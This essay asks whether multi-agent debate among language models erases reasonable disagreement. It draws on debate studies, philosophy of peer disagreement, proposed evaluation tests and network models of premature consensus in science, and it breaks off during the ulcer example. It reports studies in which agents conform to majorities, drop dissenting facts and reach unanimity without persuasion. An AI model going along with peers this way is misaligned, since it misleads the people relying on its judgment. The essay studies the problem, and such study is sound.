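# Does debate among AI agents preserve or erase reasonable disagreement?

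## The question and the three ways AI agents are set to argue

Multi-agent debate is a family of methods in which several AI agents work on the same question and respond to one another before a result is produced. Each agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with its own instructions and record of the conversation. The agents may be copies of one model or models from different companies. Developers built most of these methods to make answers more accurate and tested them mostly on questions with known answers. People now also use them for questions of policy, ethics and research strategy, on which informed people often still disagree after hearing each other out.

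Suppose a city council asks a panel of seven AI agents whether the city should adopt a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every resident with no conditions attached. Four agents say yes, arguing that an unconditional payment reaches people whom means-tested benefits miss and costs little to administer. Three say no, arguing that the same money would do more for the poorest residents if it went only to them, and that a city cannot stop its taxpayers from moving away. What should the council get back? It could get a simple "yes", a "yes, by four votes to three", a unanimous yes after a round of discussion, a ranked list of schemes with the basic income at the top, or a page that sets out both positions and the facts and priorities each depends on.

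A good procedure would treat the split differently depending on its cause. If the three dissenters misread a budget table, someone should correct them and the dissent should end. If the two camps looked at different studies, they should pool the studies and see whether they still disagree. But they may all have read the same studies, made no mistakes, and still disagree about how to weigh the drawback of paying the well-off against the benefit of not making anyone apply. The question is then underdetermined, meaning that the available evidence and sound reasoning do not single out one answer. In that case, further discussion would not correct any error, and a seven-to-nothing result would misinform the council.

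### Peer debate, judged debate and tournaments

In peer debate, agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set out the pattern that much later work follows. Each agent first answers alone. A program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds. It has become standard to settle any remaining differences by majority vote. The output is one answer, sometimes with a vote count.

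In the revision step, the basic income panel's four yes agents each read six other answers, three for and three against. The three no agents each read four for and two against. Only the no agents see a majority against their own view, so any tendency to go along with the larger group pushes the panel toward yes. Du and colleagues did find their agents rather "agreeable", perhaps because models are trained to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn produced longer debates and better final answers.

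An alternative can drop out of a peer debate when agents revise, and again at the vote, which discards the three noes even if all three agents still hold to them. It can also be missing from the start if, for example, no agent thinks of a trial in a single district. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KITA AI* that later steps in their own system, where agents speak for the different groups a policy would affect, cannot recover a viewpoint that the panel never included. The reasons for a position may also disappear before the position does. Du and colleagues noticed that agents tended to leave the facts they disagreed on out of the final answer. This removes inventions from a short biography, one of their test tasks, but in a discussion of basic income it would remove a large part of what the council needs to know. In an example on basic income from *The Deliberative Illusion*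 (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents begin with distinct pieces of evidence and careful qualifications, and finish with a consensus that omits most of the detail.

Judged debate is older and had a different original purpose. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge (a human in the original proposal, often another model since) reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each agent is trained to maximize its chance of winning.

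To use this procedure, the council would have to reduce seven agents to two speakers. The trial in a single district would come up only if one of the two opened with it. The exchange then follows a single line of argument, because Irving and colleagues deliberately do not ask for a survey of all the considerations. An agent that changes its answer halfway loses. In their example about where to go on vacation, a debater who proposes Alaska and switches to Hawaii after hearing the case for Bali should lose to the advocate of Bali. Two speakers who worked towards a compromise on basic income would be playing badly. The verdict removes one of the two remaining answers, and once training is over the system can stop after the opening answers, so a user may never see the objections.

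The design allows for unsettled questions in one way. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. A debater in the vacation example could argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, and a debater before the council could argue that the evidence on basic income does not decide the matter. Irving and colleagues also recognized that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to claim that nobody can know.

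*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, by Liang and colleagues (2023), falls between these two procedures. Researchers usually cite it together with Du's paper as an origin of peer debate, although it uses a judge. One agent argues the affirmative side and a second is told to disagree. The judge stops the exchange when it finds a correct solution or, if the rounds run out first, extracts one from the transcript. The disagreement was meant to produce one better answer by countering the tendency of single models to stick to their first answer when asked to reflect on it.

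Tournament ranking handles many candidates. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), a system that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. One agent generates hypotheses from the scientific literature, another groups similar ones to keep the search varied, and a third reviews them for correctness and novelty. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates, and turns the wins and losses into chess-style ratings. Another agent refines and combines the top-ranked ideas, which go back into the tournament, and a final agent writes a research proposal.

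If the council ran a tournament, it would enter the citywide payment, the trial in one district, larger targeted benefits and no change, and would get back a list ordered by rating. The list can include every option, but someone who reads only the first few entries won't see the rest. In a system like Co-Scientist, the leading ideas also get the refinement, so an idea that loses its early comparisons misses work that might have improved it. If targeted benefits are better for the poorest and the citywide payment is better for people those benefits miss, it may be that neither option beats the other, and a single ordered list has no good way to record that.

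### When it matters that a disagreement disappears

The early tests gave researchers little reason to worry about any of this, because the tasks had answers that could be checked. Irving and colleagues tried judged debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs that could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing pixels to a judge that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. Du and colleagues tested debate on arithmetic, school mathematics, exam questions, biographies of computer scientists and chess. On arithmetic, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among agents that never read each other's answers got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. Liang and colleagues used 200 trick questions in arithmetic and a set of ambiguous Chinese sentences to translate into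 English. A sentence can have several good translations, but these came with reference versions and known wrong readings. Later work on judged debate also used questions with checkable answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) measures how often a judge picks the right answer to a reading question about a short story that the judge cannot see.

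On such questions, disagreement often disappears because an agent has corrected a mistake. In one problem from Du and colleagues, two agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 and the other 595. After reading its partner's working, the first agent changed its answer to 560 and then to 595, which is correct.

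The disappearance is harmless, though, only if the panel has reached the right answer, and even on factual questions a split carries information. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether 600 computer programs were correct, a task Shu chose because running a program against its tests shows who is right. Before any discussion, the majority was right on 65.3% of the programs that split the panel four to three and on 85.5% of the others, so a four-to-three vote was a sign that the majority was more likely to be wrong. Shu then let the judges read each other's verdicts and reasons. Among the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the unanimity rate, meaning the share on which all seven agree, rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. By the third round every wrong decision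 was unanimous, so none of the errors could be spotted from a split vote.

An underdetermined question has no answer key to check the surviving position against. If the basic income panel moves from 4–3 to 7–0, the shift may have come from the larger camp's numbers or from leanings that all the models picked up in training. Wan and colleagues found that their agents' final stances remained tied to the underlying model's prior leanings. Yet the council will naturally read the unanimity as a sign that the case is strong. It also does not learn when the other answer would have been better, such as when taxpayers are unusually free to leave.

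Losing disagreement on a question like this is not always a fault. A council has to decide, and it can settle a matter by vote without implying that the losing side reasoned badly. An agent may also change its mind because it met a good argument. Some positions should be dropped even when several others should stay, depending on whether a competent and informed party could still hold them after hearing the objections. Applying that test takes more philosophy than the engineering papers supply. Instructing an agent to keep dissenting regardless of the merits would also mislead the council.

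### Disagreement, uncertainty and variety

Discussions of these systems often conflate three properties that can vary separately. The first is disagreement between agents, which means that different agents on a panel give different answers. Wan and colleagues measure it by stance entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of agents that take a given position and the sum runs over the positions. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two positions would score 1, a four-to-three split scores 0.99, six to one scores 0.59, and unanimity scores 0.

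A single agent is uncertain when it spreads its probability over several possible answers. Take seven copies of one model, each with a 57% chance of saying yes to basic income. The most likely result is a four-to-three split in favour, which happens about three times in ten, even though all the copies hold the same view. If each agent instead reports whichever answer it finds more probable, all seven say yes and stance entropy falls to zero, but every agent is still close to undecided. Another panel might have four agents certain of yes and three certain of no. It would also split four to three, so the council could not tell from that vote count whether the agents disagreed or were each undecided.

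Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, took separate readings of this kind on 50 survey questions about political and social issues, none with a correct answer. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement with a peer's message in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the panel, while agents told to be hostile did so in 10% to 19%. Yet in more than nine comparisons out of ten, an agent's last choice was the same as its first. For the two models whose internal probabilities could be inspected, the probability of the option an agent already held stayed close to its maximum even after a peer had argued against it. So agreement in what agents write is a poor guide to whether they have changed position, at least in panels like Qian's. Shu's judges, by contrast, came to agree after one round, which is a reason not to expect the same result for all models and all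 kinds of question.

The variety of views in a final report can differ from the disagreement among the agents that produced it. A panel can split four to three and give the council only a "yes", while a single model can write a page for and a page against. Microsoft's Researcher tool has a Model Council mode, in early access, in which a GPT model and a Claude model work on the same question simultaneously. The user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each adds. This gives the output some variety, whatever the quality of the disagreement behind it. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues go further by treating a failure to converge as a result worth reporting to policymakers, with the reasons for each position, though they warn against treating the agents' debate as a public consultation.

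### Where the evidence comes from

Formal models are the most general source and the furthest from real transcripts. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, prove that when agents are similar in ability or give similar responses, debate can converge on the majority's opinion, including a misconception that the models share through their training data. Such a proof shows why something happens under certain assumptions, but not whether actual models meet them. Formal models also simplify heavily. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) borrows its mathematics from the physics of magnets and reduces each agent's output to one of two states. Its predictions fit the accompanying experiments, but a two-state model cannot represent the trial in a single district or distinguish between two agents who say yes for incompatible reasons.

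Controlled experiments can isolate causes. An agent that changes its answer after a debate might have changed it anyway, so Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked agents to reconsider without seeing their peers' answers. On exam questions over which five agents had disagreed, the answer still changed in 37% of the agent-and-question pairs. Among the pairs where it did not change, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer once the agents saw what the others had chosen. Without the first figure, a reader would greatly overestimate the peers' influence. When a question has an answer key, researchers can also count corrections and new errors. On opinion questions, they can show that positions or facts were lost, as Wan and colleagues do when they report that discussion erased up to 72% of the facts critical to an issue, but they need a further standard to judge which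 of the lost positions were worth keeping.

Systems in use provide the least evidence, though it concerns the cases that matter in practice. Google DeepMind began offering Co-Scientist to individual researchers in 2026, after trials with scientists at more than 100 institutions, and previewed a version for organisations such as Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories. The company's description of the system covers the purpose of the tournament that ranks hypotheses and what the scientist finally reads. To learn what was lost in the tournament, someone would have to check whether a specialist would have defended the hypotheses near the bottom of the list.

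## When disagreement is reasonable, and how to tell whether a method has destroyed it

A specialist who defends a low-ranked hypothesis may have good grounds for it or may have misjudged the evidence. To tell which, we need an account of when competent people can reasonably disagree about the same evidence. Some philosophers say they never can. If that is true, a panel of AI agents that moves from a 4–3 vote to 7–0 might only be doing what reason requires. But neither these philosophers nor their opponents would approve of a unanimous yes to a question that the evidence leaves open.

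### Where open questions come from

Sometimes the evidence fits two theories. In the early twentieth century, researchers disagreed over whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) recounts how an influential 1954 study convinced the field that bacteria could not live in the stomach. The study was flawed, but the acid theory prevailed until Warren and Marshall overturned it in the 1980s. The council's question about basic income is similar. If people keep their jobs during a two-year trial, the result cannot show whether an unconditional income does not discourage work or whether few people give up a job for a payment that will stop in two years.

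In other cases people agree on what the evidence is but weigh it differently. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that scientists share several criteria for a good theory, including accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that these do not give them a rule for choosing between theories. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy explained more simply than Ptolemy's earth-centred system why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, but it predicted their positions no better and clashed with the physics of the time. An astronomer who cared most about consistency with physics had a decent reason to stay with Ptolemy.

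The purpose of the work can also change the weights. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) describes two nineteenth-century models of photosynthesis. Justus von Liebig developed one to improve crops, and Adolf Baeyer developed the other to explain the role of formaldehyde. Scientists valued both models until the 1920s and used parts of them in new ones. Climate scientists today also judge a model by different standards depending on whether they need global averages or a regional simulation.

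People can also agree about all the facts and still want different things. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the political philosopher John Rawls used the phrase "burdens of judgment" for the reasons sincere and competent people keep disagreeing in a free society. He listed six: evidence is complex and conflicting, people give the same considerations different weights, concepts are vague at the edges, people's life experiences shape their judgments, there are different kinds of moral considerations on both sides, and no set of institutions has room for every value. Even with perfect forecasts about basic income, the council would still face conflicts of value, because no study could settle how much a larger payment to the poorest is worth compared with sparing everyone an application.

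Some splits on a panel have other causes. In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman describes Early, who hears a forecast of rain at six o'clock and goes to bed, and Late, who stays up and hears a revised forecast. They disagree the next morning, but only until Late mentions the revision. Feldman also points out that people can seem to disagree when they don't, as when one person says that pornography does harm and another says that it should be legal. Similarly, one agent might say yes to basic income because it would reduce poverty, and another no because targeted benefits would reduce it more, without disagreeing about any fact. It makes sense to rule out unshared evidence and merely apparent disagreement before calling a question underdetermined.

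### Can the same evidence support two answers?

Feldman thinks two people cannot reasonably disagree, at least when they have shared what they know and are "epistemic peers", meaning roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning and background knowledge. His uniqueness thesis holds that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards a claim (believing it, disbelieving it or suspending judgment). Permissivists deny this and hold that the same evidence sometimes makes more than one attitude rational.

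Suppose a detective has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, and knows that only one of them can be guilty. Feldman's point is that she does not get to pick. Evidence against Righty counts in Lefty's favour, and so she should suspend judgment. One might object that two detectives could weigh the evidence differently, one making more of the fact that Lefty embezzled money and the other of the suspicion that Righty had an affair. Feldman replies that they should then explain why they weigh it as they do. His argument comes to this:

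- P1: Evidence for one answer counts against its rival, so equally good evidence for both justifies belief in neither.
- P2: People who weigh the evidence differently, or who start from different principles, need a reason to prefer their own way of doing so.
- P3: Once they have shared those reasons, the reasons favour one side or they favour neither.
- Conclusion: Either one side is mistaken or both should suspend judgment.

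Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, accepts that no single way of weighing the evidence could support both a claim and its denial, but she rejects premise P2. She thinks there are several permissible ways of weighing evidence, which she calls epistemic standards, and that they sometimes give different answers. An atheist called Sally can regard theism as reasonable and still think her own standards are more likely to lead her to the truth. Sally cannot show this without relying on those standards, but a defender of uniqueness must also rely on his own standards to show that they are the only rational ones. If everyone needed independent grounds for their most basic standards, nobody would be justified in believing much.

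Roger White had raised a related worry in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). He describes a permissivist who can either study the evidence on some question or take one of two pills at random, one of which will make her believe the claim and the other disbelieve it. If both beliefs are rational on the evidence, why study it? Schoenfield answers that a pill would either leave her with a belief that conflicts with her standards or replace the standards themselves, and she trusts the ones she has. Studying the evidence and taking a pill may look equally good from a neutral standpoint, but not from hers. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, thinks this answer fails, though he looks for a better one that also appeals to standards. Even if Schoenfield's defence succeeds, it is of limited use to a council reading the answers of seven agents, because the council occupies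 something like the neutral standpoint. The defence would entitle each agent to its own view without giving the council a reason to prefer any of them.

The uniqueness thesis looks least plausible when belief comes in degrees. Philosophers express a degree of belief, or credence, as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other slightly lower, who each consider the other perfectly reasonable. If the uniqueness thesis is true, at least one of them is irrational. Schoenfield asks how many black ravens a person must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black, and finds it hard to believe that the answer is exactly, say, 28. According to Kelly, even White argued for the thesis at length but stopped short of endorsing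 it.

These cases are the easiest for a permissivist to defend, but they are the least relevant to the basic income panel, whose members are split between yes and no, not between 0.70 and 0.68. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze, 2022) argues specifically against the idea that one body of evidence could permit both belief and disbelief. Permissivists who defend that idea tend to cite real disputes, such as the one among palaeontologists over what killed the dinosaurs. Alvin Goldman has observed that people rarely share all of their evidence, since each has lived a different life, and this might explain such disputes without permissivism. Schoenfield doubts this explanation because palaeontologists get their relevant evidence from books and papers that they can all read. If ordinary experiences, such as visits to different grocery stores, counted as evidence about dinosaurs, it would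 be hard to explain why a palaeontologist knows more about them than a philosopher does. Differences in life history cannot explain a split among seven copies of one AI model that have read the same documents. Different standards probably cannot explain it either, unless the copies' instructions gave them different ones, so the remaining explanation is chance.

The council does not need philosophers to settle this. If the evidence on basic income leaves the matter open, a permissivist would say that both camps may be reasonable, so the council should hear about both. Feldman would say that neither camp should believe its answer, because in serious moral, political and scientific disputes the evidence is modest to begin with and the existence of thoughtful opponents cancels it. The council would then hear seven agents agree that nobody knows, which is very different from hearing seven say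 yes. Feldman also separates belief from action. Two travellers at an unmarked fork can each choose a path, because standing still would be worse, without believing that it is the right one. In the same way, a council can vote for a basic income without believing that it is the right policy.

### What equals should do when they find that they disagree

Even when two people can reasonably reach different conclusions, it may not be reasonable for them to keep those conclusions after comparing notes. Conciliationists hold that they should move towards each other. David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), gave the example of a restaurant bill, which Jehle and Fitelson (2009) use in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* to show the idea's appeal. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly, and two of them work out the shares in their heads. Say the bill is $180,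 and one friend gets $43.20 each while the other gets $45. If the two have been equally reliable in the past, neither has good reason to assume that the other made the mistake.

Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), defended the strictest version, the equal weight view, which gives a peer's opinion as much weight as one's own. If one peer has a credence of 0.8 that basic income would reduce poverty in the city and another has 0.2, both should move to (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.5. They would then agree, but both would be undecided about whether the scheme would work.

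The same rule gives a less reassuring result on a panel of seven, with four agents at 0.8 and three at 0.2. All seven move to the average, which is 3.8 ÷ 7, or about 0.54. If they must then answer yes or no, they all say yes, although each puts the chance of yes only slightly above even. The final vote would be the same if the three dissenters had copied the majority.

| What the agents do | The four who began at 0.8 | The three who began at 0.2 | Vote |
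|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their views | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4–3 |
| Give every view equal weight | 0.54 | 0.54 | 7–0 |
| Adopt the majority's view | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7–0 |

So conciliation does not justify adopting the majority's view. Kelly gives the example of two theists and an atheist. The atheist would get too little weight if all three adopted the theists' original view, and too much if all three became agnostics. Advocates of equal weight need degrees of belief to say anything sensible about such a group, and a panel that reports only votes discards that information.

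Kelly rejects the equal weight view because it ignores how good the original evidence was. Suppose one peer has a credence of 0.2 and the other 0.8, and the evidence supports 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, even though only the second peer misread the evidence. Or suppose the evidence supports 0.3, and two peers misjudge it at 0.7 and 0.9. They average their views, settle at 0.8, and on the equal weight view are now perfectly reasonable. AI agents that share a misconception could do the same very quickly. On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, people should take into account both the original evidence and their peers' different readings of it. Feldman (2009) moved in a similar direction, concluding that there is no general rule for disagreements beyond following the evidence, including evidence about one's own mistakes.

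Kelly thinks that a large number of peers can still outweigh almost any argument, but that it matters whether they reached their opinions independently. In one of his examples, a mathematician finds a correct proof and shows it to four colleagues separately, making sure that none has influenced another. All four say the proof is unsound, and she should become less confident even though she is right. Agents that revise after reading each other's answers are no longer independent in this way. Any evidence their opinions provide was already there in the first round, before they saw how the others had answered, and later unanimity adds little to it unless new arguments came up in between.

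Elga argued that conciliation would not leave people with no convictions at all, because people who disagree about one issue in a messy moral or political dispute usually disagree about many related ones, and so do not regard each other as equally reliable judges. Schoenfield argues instead that people should lose confidence when a disagreement suggests that their own belief may be *irrational*. Two different answers to a restaurant bill suggest this, because only one can be a rational response to the numbers. But when a question has several rational answers, learning that a peer gave another of them is no sign that one's own is irrational. On this view, no single revision rule can suit every question put to a panel.

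### When is a consensus worth trusting?

In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher of science Helen Longino set out four norms for a community whose agreement deserves to count as knowledge. The community needs recognized venues for criticism. Its members must change their views in response to good criticism. They need some shared public standards, so that a criticism can be relevant to people who do not already agree with it. And they must treat each other as equal in intellectual authority, tempered by differences in what they know, so that agreement comes from discussion and not from anyone's power. Peer debate among AI agents provides a venue, but it does not guarantee that agents will change their views in response to good criticism. If they drift towards whichever answer more of them hold, the size of the majority is influencing the outcome in the way that power would in Longino's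 account.

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for keeping dissent alive in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true or, more often, contain part of the truth that the popular one lacks. Even when it is false, people who never have to answer it come to hold the true opinion as a prejudice, with little idea of the reasons for it. Mill added that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, not only from their own teachers. This is a problem for any system that assigns an agent to dissent, since the agent may produce weaker arguments than a real opponent would, and nobody on the panel would notice. Wu and O'Connor survey a more practical case for dissent, which is that a community that agrees too early stops testing the alternatives.

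Neither Mill nor Longino says exactly what a group should report when some members remain unconvinced at the end of a discussion. John Beatty and Alfred Moore addressed this question in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They argued that a conclusion is worth trusting because of the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that unanimity is a poor sign of that quality. If a minority that the others could not dismiss still disagrees at the end, that is evidence that the group heard serious objections. Demanding unanimity gives people a motive to hide such a minority. Beatty and Moore instead recommended "deliberative acceptance", in which members agree to let a conclusion stand as the group's own while being open about who does not personally believe it.

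Together these arguments suggest five tests for any method that takes in several views and produces one result.

1. Survival: Are the defensible positions that went in still there at the end, apart from any that an argument defeated?
2. Reasons: Does each surviving position still come with the evidence and priorities that support it?
3. Cause: Did agents change their answers because of arguments, or because of how many others held each answer?
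4. Openness: Would someone who read only the result learn that the question is open?
5. Reopening: Could someone take the question up again later, knowing what would change the answer?

The survival and reasons tests come mostly from Mill, the cause test from Longino and from Kelly's mathematician, and the openness test from Beatty and Moore. The reopening test also comes partly from Mill, who thought that even the best-supported beliefs rest only on a standing invitation to prove them wrong. The cause test is the hardest to apply, because the transcript of a debate does not show why an agent changed its answer. Finding out requires an experiment. For example, some agents could see the arguments without the count, others could see the count without the arguments, and a third group could answer again without seeing any peers' responses, as in the study by Hao and colleagues.

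The tests require very little for the restaurant bill. Suppose four agents say $43.20 and three say $45, and one of the four points out that $45 is what each person would owe with a 25% tip. Nobody could defend $45 after that, so its disappearance is no loss, and a result that called the matter open would be wrong. The cause test still matters, because if the three switched because they were outnumbered, the panel was right by luck and would have settled on $45 if the numbers had been reversed. The working should also stay in the record so that someone can check it.

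A panel that discussed ulcers in 1955 would have needed all five tests. The new study was a real argument against bacteria, and an agent would have been right to become more confident in the acid theory after reading it. But a competent researcher could still have suspected that the study had missed something. A good result would have named acid as the more likely cause, kept the bacterial theory along with the observations in its favour, and noted that the case against it depended heavily on one study. Someone with a better way of looking for bacteria would then have known that the question was worth reopening. A bare "acid" would have failed four of the tests, and nobody could have judged it on the fifth, because the answer alone doesn't show why the dissenters gave in.

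The reopening test works differently for basic income. New data might change the forecasts, but a city could also reverse its decision because a new council cares more about the size of payments and less about sparing people an application. The result therefore has to state which priority each answer depends on, though it may still include a decision. "Yes, by four votes to three, mainly because the majority put more weight on reaching people who never apply" passes the openness test and gives the council something to act on, but it passes the reasons test only if the result also includes the minority's case.

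### Some positions should disappear

A method could do well on most of these tests by never dropping anything, but that would also be a failure, and on some subjects a dangerous one. Reporters who gave equal space to climate scientists and to people who denied that humans were warming the planet left many readers thinking that scientists were evenly split. Feldman has doubts about hard cases, but he is sure that someone who has looked carefully at the evidence and still thinks the stars explain people's personalities has made a mistake.

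In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), the philosophers of science Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed four conditions that together make dissent harmful to knowledge. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it reduces risks to producers by increasing risks to the public, and those two sets of risks fall on different people. Industry-funded attacks on climate science fit these conditions well. The damage they describe includes scientists losing time answering bad objections and becoming afraid to state their findings as strongly as the evidence allows.

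Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín are more doubtful that a general rule can identify which dissent deserves an answer. In *Are There Limits to Scientists' Obligations to Seek and Engage Dissenters?* (2014), they examined two popular requirements, that dissenters respond to criticism of their own views and that they share some standards with the people they criticize. They concluded that neither requirement picks out the dissent that deserves an answer. They did not conclude that all dissent does, and they thought that scientists may sometimes have a duty to look for dissent that nobody has yet voiced. The same may well apply to a panel whose agents were all trained on similar data.

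For AI panels, the survival test needs a list of defensible positions from outside the panel. If the agents decide for themselves which views are defensible, a method that erases a view will also erase the evidence that it mattered. Specialists who disagree with one another could write the list before the debate begins and add any good positions the agents come up with. An evaluator can then count the defensible positions that the method lost and the indefensible ones that it kept. The evaluator needs both counts, because a panel can avoid losing good answers by repeating every opening answer, and it will rarely keep a bad minority view if it always agrees. Where the specialists cannot agree whether a position belongs on the list, the result can include it along with the objection it has not yet answered.

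## Network models of scientists who agree too soon

A group can also drop a view before anyone has tested it properly. Philosophers of science have produced this premature consensus in simulated communities whose members are honest, share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability, so it doesn't require bad reasoning or social pressure. The simulated researchers are much simpler than language models, but a programmer can change who talks to whom and see whether the community still adopts the better theory.

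### A choice between two drugs

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced the basic model in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), and Zollman applied it to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). It is a version of the "two-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to find out which of two slot machines pays better by playing them. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with a group of doctors. They all know that drug A works half the time. Drug B is new, and its success rate is either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, where e is a small number. In the simulations B is the better drug, but the doctors don't know that.

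Each doctor starts with a random credence that B is better than A. In every round, doctors with a credence above 0.5 give B to n patients, and the others give A to n patients. All the doctors then look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. Everyone already knows how well A works, so results for A don't change anyone's mind. The group therefore learns about B only while at least one doctor still favours it.

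Suppose k of the n patients on B recover. If B's success rate is 0.5 + e, the probability of that result is proportional to (0.5 + e)^k × (0.5 − e)^(n − k), since each patient fails to recover with probability 0.5 − e. If the rate is 0.5 − e, the two brackets swap places. Dividing one expression by the other gives Bayes' rule for this model:

new odds for B = old odds for B × ((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(2k − n)

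The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures, so a batch raises the odds if it has more successes than failures and lowers them if it has fewer.

Zollman used e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, so B works 50.1% of the time. A doctor with a credence of 0.53 has odds of 0.53 ÷ 0.47, or about 1.13. She gives B to 1,000 patients and 480 recover. The exponent is 960 − 1,000 = −40, and 0.501 ÷ 0.499 is about 1.004, so she multiplies her odds by 1.004^(−40), or about 0.85. Her new odds are 0.96, a credence of 0.49. She now thinks A is slightly more likely to be better, so she stops testing B.

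She was only slightly unlucky, since a drug that works 50.1% of the time will cure 480 or fewer patients out of 1,000 in about one of every ten batches. She also made no mistake, because 480 successes are evidence against B. But if she was the last doctor using B, the group will never get the evidence that would have corrected her.

### Who hears about the bad results

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better. Only the two above 0.5 test it. Each gets a disappointing result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each result multiplies the odds that it is better by two thirds. Once all four have heard both results, their credences fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody favours the new treatment any more, so nobody tests it again. When the new treatment really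 is better, this happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

Suppose the four researchers were arranged in a ring with the two testers on opposite sides, so that each tester heard only from the two sceptics, who weren't testing. The researcher at 0.66 would then know only her own result, so her confidence would fall to about 0.56 and she would run another experiment. The researcher at 0.51 would still give up, and the two sceptics, who would hear from both testers, would become more sceptical. But both sceptics would also hear the results of the remaining tester's next experiment.

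The same thing happens with the doctors. In a complete network of ten, where everyone sees everyone's results, a batch of 480 successes reaches all ten. That batch alone can turn anyone with a credence between 0.50 and 0.54 away from B. In a ring, it reaches only the doctor who ran it and her two neighbours. The others keep relying on their own patients, who may be doing better.

Zollman simulated rings, complete networks and "wheels", in which one member of a ring is also linked to everybody else. He ran each layout 10,000 times at each size. At every size, the rings ended up with the better option most often, followed by the wheels and then the complete networks. He then tested every possible network of three to six agents. Among those with six, the share of possible links present predicted success better than any other common measure of network shape, and sparser networks did better. Four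 of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two.

Sparse groups were more reliable because fewer of their members switched at once. When B did worse than expected, about four times as many agents switched in a complete six-agent network as in the most reliable one. When only one agent was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no agents testing it in the next round.

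The ring was slower because good evidence also spreads slowly around it. The five fastest networks were all either complete or no more than three links short of complete. Zollman didn't think either speed or accuracy was more important in general. A community should limit what its members hear if it must get the right answer however long that takes, but not if it needs an answer quickly.

In Du and colleagues' version of peer debate, every agent reads every other agent's answer, so the panel is a complete network. The bandit model is only a partial match, though, because it describes a group that stops exploring too soon, and debating agents usually gather no new evidence between rounds. It more closely matches a system that decides what to investigate next, like Co-Scientist, in which an idea that loses its early comparisons gets less further work.

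### Did this happen with ulcers?

Ulcer research became the standard real-world example of the "Zollman effect", Rosenstock and colleagues' name for the advantage of sparse networks. In the 1954 study that seemed to rule out bacteria, Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria that were there. On Zollman's reading, the scientists who then gave up on bacteria each behaved sensibly, but some might have gone on looking if fewer of them had known about the study.

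In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked whether the bacterial theory still had many supporters for Palmer to convert. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers, published between 1943 and 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in any detail. Some form of the word "acid" appeared in 145.

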